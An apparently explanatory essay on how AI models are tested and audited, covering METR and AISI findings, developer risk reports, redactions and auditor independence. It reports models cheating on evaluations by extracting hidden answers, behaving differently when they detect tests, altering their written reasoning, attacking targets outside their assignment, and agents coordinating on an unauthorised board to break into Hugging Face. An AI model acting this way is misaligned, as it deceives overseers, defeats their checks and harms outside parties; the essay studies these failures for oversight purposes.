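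### Scoring

Even when a test goes well, the evaluator has to decide what counts as success. METR measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's "time horizon". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure is more relevant to a business that needs reliable work.

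Cheating was a larger problem when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

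None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success treats finding an answer as the same as working it out. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Cheating rates may also depend on how the instructions are worded, so another evaluator could get different figures from the same model.

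METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, partly because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference is reasonable, but it rests largely on evidence from outside METR's test. OpenAI supplied the other scores and also had to approve METR's post before publication.

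More than one evaluator has found this problem, in more than one model. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

Scoring rules can also change which model looks better. HealthBench, a test of health advice, tends to give longer answers higher scores, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trails it by 56.5 to 57.0 afterwards. The adjustment doesn't change the answers, but a hospital choosing by score would pick GPT-5.5 without it and GPT-5.6 Sol with it.

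### Evaluation awareness

A model may be able to detect when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This is a more serious problem than a small sample, because even a million clean trials would show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early case from 2025. Anthropic's model showed signs of recognising a test about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal patterns associated with recognising artificial scenarios, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

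This experiment is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw its behaviour change. But the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models when these patterns were suppressed, so evaluation awareness seems to account for only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that the mechanism was fairly harmless, and that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. A user would still have reason to worry if that reminder were missing in ordinary use.

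Rates of evaluation awareness were higher in 2026, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that, given the short time and the high awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's real tendencies.

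More realistic tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. On tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that awareness expressed in its reasoning does not explain its advantage. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness than its predecessor.

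All of these rates depend mainly on what models write in their reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports an OpenAI test of how well models can control their written reasoning. With reasoning of moderate length, Astra altered it as instructed 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. A future fall in measured test awareness could therefore mean that models recognise tests less often, or only that they write about it less often.

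Research by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, supports the same conclusion. According to Krywko, Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that of newer models no longer did.

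Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if some unsafe models recognise the test. Suppose a test passes every safe model and catches 90% of the unsafe models that do not recognise it. If no unsafe model recognises it, a safe model is 10 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (a likelihood ratio of 10). If half of unsafe models recognise the test and behave well throughout, 55% of unsafe models pass and the ratio falls to about 1.8. Repeating the test could not raise the ratio above 2, because the models that recognise it would pass every time.

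METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported this open misbehaviour, so METR thought it would probably have caught worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Taken too far, this argument would make every result bad news, but evaluators do need evidence that would look different for a well-behaved model and a model that has learned to hide its faults. Anthropic's experiment with internal patterns is one attempt to get such evidence.

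Auditors can also sample what models do in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, argues that auditors need to observe a model when it has not detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling does not let auditors anticipate problems. Both points seem right. Sampling can show whether test results carry over to ordinary use, but someone has to test for rare and severe failures before a model reaches the public.

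### Failures that testing has found

Despite these limits, testing does find serious problems. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated trials based on real incidents. AISI gave the model a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and watched whether it stayed within the exercise. Other AI models simulated all the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system.

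Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Financial Express notes that GPT-5.5 went through a smaller set of tests. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so these figures describe the model, not the product that customers use.

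OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, OpenAI planted forbidden targets around very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4% of runs at its maximum setting, and Astra never did. AISI's test also measured whether a model would attack something outside its assignment, but it made Astra look more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had warned that the zero result for Astra covered only two planted services and provided limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's result supports that warning.

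The AISI trials also suggested that clearer instructions can reduce such attacks. According to AISI figures in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first figure is well below 29.2%, probably because the set-up or the definition of an attack differed, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the large drop. A company using such a model has good reason to state limits explicitly, but also to keep other protections in place, because some attacks still occurred.

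AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. In these trials, such awareness could make a model look worse than it is, since it might attack only because it believes that nobody can get hurt. The trials show that Astra can behave this way in a simulation, but not that it would do so elsewhere.

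There are still reasons not to dismiss the result. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor safeguard if the belief can be wrong, and in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. AISI also disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests in 2026.

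AISI could design the Astra trials because it knew from earlier incidents what to look for. It says that finding kinds of failure no previous model has shown is an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

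## What outside reviews of AI companies have found

How dangerous a model is depends partly on how its developer uses it, including how much work staff hand over to it and how closely they watch the results. Tests of the model alone therefore cannot determine how dangerous it is. Some developers now publish risk reports, in which they present arguments and evidence about how much risk their models pose. A few have let outsiders check these arguments against internal records.

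METR has done much of this work, and its list of updates includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Most of the detailed evidence therefore concerns one company, and a company that invites reviewers may differ from those that don't. The table compares three of METR's projects at Anthropic with a study of four companies and an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents.

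| Subject and publication date | Question | Time and access | Main finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Is the risk very low, as Anthropic argued? | About ten weeks; full risk report, internal material, one staff interview | Yes | METR had to assume that Anthropic answered honestly |
| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Is the risk very low, as Anthropic argued? | Risk report and some non-public material | Yes, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate | The staff survey was too small and coarse to show much |
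| AI agents inside four companies, May 2026 | Could agents start running without permission? | Four-week window; best internal models and non-public information | Plausibly, on a small scale | Companies could withdraw silently |
| Attack on Hugging Face, August 2026 | What did OpenAI's agents do, and why? | Brief investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning | About 700 agents joined the attack | METR had to infer the motive |
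| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Is AI speeding up progress? | 11 weeks; internal data and about 15 interviews | Progress was about twice as fast as before | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version |

### The 2025 sabotage review

In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic's case rested mainly on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

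For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of data from Anthropic's tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.

Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Such pressure may teach a model to leave bad motives out of its reasoning, so overseers learn less from reading it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. Even a developer acting in good faith can misinform a reviewer, and a follow-up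 question can reveal the error.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but thought Anthropic was too confident in parts of its argument. Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests, or to pursue bad aims, without writing anything about it. METR considered this unlikely to create significant risk, largely because the model's abilities were limited, so the same evidence would be much less reassuring about a more capable model.

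Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models, based partly on an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into training it. METR saw the estimates and some of the method but could not directly verify the figures. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published.

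That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but a single interview is weak evidence. Suppose one in five relevant employees would know that an answer was false and tell the reviewer. One interview would expose a false answer 20% of the time, so a true answer would be only 1.25 times as likely as a false one to pass the check. Fifteen independent interviews would expose a false answer about 96% of the time and raise that ratio to about 28. Fifteen real interviews would expose fewer false answers, because colleagues often share the same information and the same reasons to keep quiet.

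METR was more comfortable with Anthropic's redactions to the public version. It compared that version with the original and found the redactions fairly small and reasonable. Of the redacted details, only those about computing power and the differences between models mattered to METR's conclusions. Readers still could not see these details, but they knew what kind of information was missing and that an outsider had read it.

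METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. It also distinguished its review, which critiqued an argument Anthropic had written, from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case. A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may miss a danger the developer never considered.

### A conclusion without enough evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

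Part of the evidence was a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all the research by itself.

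METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence when a model has many users, since some of them would probably have noticed, but it would be almost no evidence if only the developer's staff could use the model.

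A correct conclusion may be enough for someone deciding whether to use Opus 4.6, but anyone deciding whether to trust Anthropic's future risk reports should also consider the reasoning behind it. Evidence that appears after a release cannot justify the decision to release, and a developer that reaches the right conclusion on weak evidence may get the next one wrong.

The review also makes METR's agreement in other cases more informative, because it shows that METR does not endorse every report. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see the faults in the report as METR first received it.

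### Four companies and the option of silent exit

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, rather than starting from a developer's own argument. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing.

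METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed their means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the potential robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

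The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project for any reason and without public notice, which METR calls a silent exit. Readers of a report that names four companies therefore can't tell whether others started and left.

An industry can look safer than it is if companies can leave a study without the report disclosing it. Suppose half the companies that join a study have reassuring internal evidence and half have alarming evidence. If half of the companies with alarming evidence leave and all the others stay, two-thirds of the companies in the published report will have reassuring evidence. Readers who took the report as a picture of the whole industry would be misled, even though everything in it could be accurate.

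METR disclosed other compromises. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR explicitly mentioned these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor particularly relevant. It said its need for good working relationships influenced some of these choices.

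These conditions make the report's good news less informative than its bad news. METR might have left out a mild criticism to avoid conflict with the companies, so the absence of criticism means little. The report still concluded that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, which was unwelcome to all four companies. That makes the conclusion more credible, although each company had less reason to object to a conclusion about the group than to one about itself.

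### The attack on Hugging Face

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

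METR published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

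The motive is an interpretation, unlike the number of messages, which is on record. Messages between agents are good evidence of how they coordinated, but may not show why they acted, especially if their aims differed. The motive is also more useful than the count for predicting what similar agents will do next. Agents that attack only to understand a score might stop if the developer explained the scoring, while agents with other aims might not.

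Reading 70,000 items at one minute each would take one person more than 1,100 hours. Investigators with only days or weeks must therefore read a sample or have AI agents do much of the reading. A sample can miss a rare but important exchange. AI agents can read everything but may misunderstand it, and the AI auditor in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments often failed to follow up good clues. Investigators could measure how much the AI agents miss by planting known misconduct among the messages, as auditing games do with flaws in models.

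The incident also shows why a developer's statement that it knows of no serious failures can be weak evidence. For about a week after the attack, OpenAI could have made that statement sincerely. METR had recommended in its 2025 review of Anthropic that the company put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

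In its most detailed review of a single company, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If it was, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly, leaving little time to prepare for them. METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

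Anthropic tracks its models with an index that combines their scores on many benchmarks. thezvi quotes METR's main measurement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems): since October 2025, the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

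Access to scores from unreleased models made a large difference to this result. Those scores made it harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could make that argument. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October. But Anthropic supplied their scores, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the models.

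A 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty within one method of analysis, and other reasonable methods can give results outside it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The latter figure may be lower because Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, so some of its rapid progress was not new to the industry.

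Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a different objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that allowing for this jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the benchmark scores, which were the part left unredacted. He may be right, but critics cannot see that evidence and so cannot test the conclusion.

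The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, an estimate METR called very uncertain. In informal polls, staff using the newest internal model thought it made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

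Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. This fits the theory that AI was the cause, but METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the timing as evidence. Any stronger evidence for the 80% estimate is in material the public cannot read.

### What Anthropic's August report left out

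In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic revealed in the report a model more capable than any it had released. The company had also set itself a warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In the report it put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", so by its own account it had not reached the threshold.

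METR reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's Risk Report during its 11 weeks at the company, using both the public version and a fuller private one. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

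According to Rodriguez, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, just under the threshold of 2. Few readers of the public report would have guessed that the figure was so close, and the uncertainty was too large for anyone to be sure which side of the threshold the true value was on. An auditor who checked only whether the report's sentence was literally true would have passed it. Anthropic later said in a filing for its planned public share offering that it had crossed the threshold.

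METR reviewed another section of the same risk report in much less depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The two reviews came out about two weeks apart. A buyer who knew only that METR had "reviewed" the risk report could easily assume it had examined both sections equally closely.

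### The redactions in the November assessment

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

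Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a longer explanation reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off.

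The argument about a roadmap is plausible, because explaining exactly why a company's research has sped up could help competitors speed up theirs. But the explanation also covers information that Anthropic would want to keep secret for purely commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish.

The redactions were a particular problem because the evidence was ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts might have read it differently. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. thezvi suggests the United States Congress should obtain the full report, which would allow a second reading without giving the details to competitors.

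There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement here. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm an existing belief. METR also said that its staff still disagreed. Anthropic's willingness to let the conclusion appear is less persuasive, because investors might welcome faster progress, although it would alarm people who worry about safety. KSL reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month.

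### What reviewers can confirm

Reviewers can confirm specific claims about things they can inspect, such as that a survey summary miscounted an answer or that a published statement leaves out a figure in the private version. As with tests of a model, a finding of error is more reliable than a finding of no error, because one more document could reveal an error the reviewers hadn't seen.

Even with excellent access, reviewers can only judge whether claims about causes, motives and the future are plausible. For example, METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. More data might narrow disagreements about such claims. But reviewers cannot observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so their estimates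 of AI's contribution will always depend on assumptions.

Claims that nothing is missing depend most on the developer's honesty, which even AAL-2 auditors take on trust. In 2025 Anthropic told METR that it had received no internal reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. A dishonest company that had received such reports would say the same, so unless reviewers have another way to find out, the statement is very weak evidence that there were none (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

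Reviewers can reduce this dependence by running internal models themselves, choosing which records to sample and interviewing staff without managers present. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving some METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff, under a separate arrangement. During the 11-week assessment, by contrast, interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive to share. METR could tell the public about this but could not know whether the withheld information would have changed its conclusions.

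## Who pays auditors and who controls what they publish

An audited company can influence its auditor by choosing who does the work, paying for it, limiting what the auditor sees or editing the report. Each of these makes an unsafe system more likely to get a favourable report, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety. An auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt, and one that refuses may lose the work to a more lenient rival. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

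### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any who filed inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

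In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

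The repeat measurements showed that the old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, when the true figure was about 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false number would attract little attention. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants.

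The results can also be used to estimate how informative a favourable reading was under each system. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
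| Share of violations reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a favourable reading | 1.5 | 7 |

Under the old system, a compliant source was only about one and a half times as likely as a violating one to get a favourable reading. The reforms raised this to about seven times, with the same instruments and many of the same auditors.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants. The reforms therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

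Plants also polluted less once their auditors told the truth. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The direction of the average effect is more certain than its size, which depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect.

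The trial cannot show which reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat checks. Without the checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor for a better result.

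### What carries over to AI

The finding that applies best to AI audits is that the same firms reported differently under different terms. Who hired an AI evaluator is therefore worth considering even if the evaluator has integrity. The finding also fits evidence from credit ratings, which established professional firms produce. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

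The repeat measurements are harder to copy in AI audits. A second team could return to the same chimney ten days later, measure the same pollutant with the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. AI auditors have no agreed limit for most risks, and the developer may have changed the model by the time a second team arrives. Two honest teams could also get different results because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities.

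Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity or water. It had done so to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, so owners had good reason to care about the findings of an accurate report. By contrast, an AI developer that volunteers for an audit may lose little by ignoring the result.

The form of corruption may differ too. Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up many of their numbers, but there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. Pressure on an AI evaluator is more likely to affect which questions it asks, how it words its criticism and what it leaves out. These effects are subtler than false readings, and nobody has measured their size, so we can't use the 80% improvement in Gujarat to predict what similar reforms would achieve in AI.

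### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in private negotiations, because they feared that reports or departing evaluators would give trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information redacted, not the right to approve the full text of reports.

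Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and get access close to that of employees.

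METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on risks from misaligned AI.

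Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, which include the three kinds of information METR cannot see. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

An auditor's right to object publicly is valuable because undetected edits can make a good audit much weaker evidence of safety. The strict audit from the first section passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. If the developer can turn half of all failing reports into clean ones without leaving a trace, 55% of unsafe systems end up with a clean report, and the probability that a system with a clean report is safe falls from 90% to about 64%. If every removal leaves a mark, readers can treat the edited reports separately. But developers also redact harmless trade secrets,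 so marks may appear on most reports. Readers then need the auditor to tell them whether the missing material affects the conclusion.

Much depends on how Anthropic interprets its categories. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment under separate terms. That evidence was apparently neither customer data nor legal advice, but Anthropic might argue that some of it would reveal model architecture.

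First-tier reports deserve more caution. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, which is understandable because an inexperienced reviewer can make damaging mistakes. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. But this means the company under review decides whether the report is published and whether the reviewer moves up a tier. A favourable report from SecureBio would therefore be weaker evidence than the same report from METR, even if SecureBio's experts were better.

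Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. If he is right, the team's positive findings will still be credible, but when it reports nothing about some part of the company, that may only be because nobody looked there.

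### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. It calls them "embedded assessors", meaning outsiders who work temporarily at the company with access to internal systems. The table compares the terms of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Task | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
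| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
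| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved copies of the model, outputs and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, documents and researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
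| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Researchers embedded in the company | Mainly for OpenAI's own staff, with some findings published |

METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries many actions and learns from the scores they receive. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

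Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, so it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to an independent check. thezvi compares it to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An assessor has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with a company it audits if that company might buy it, though Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that money is not its main motive.

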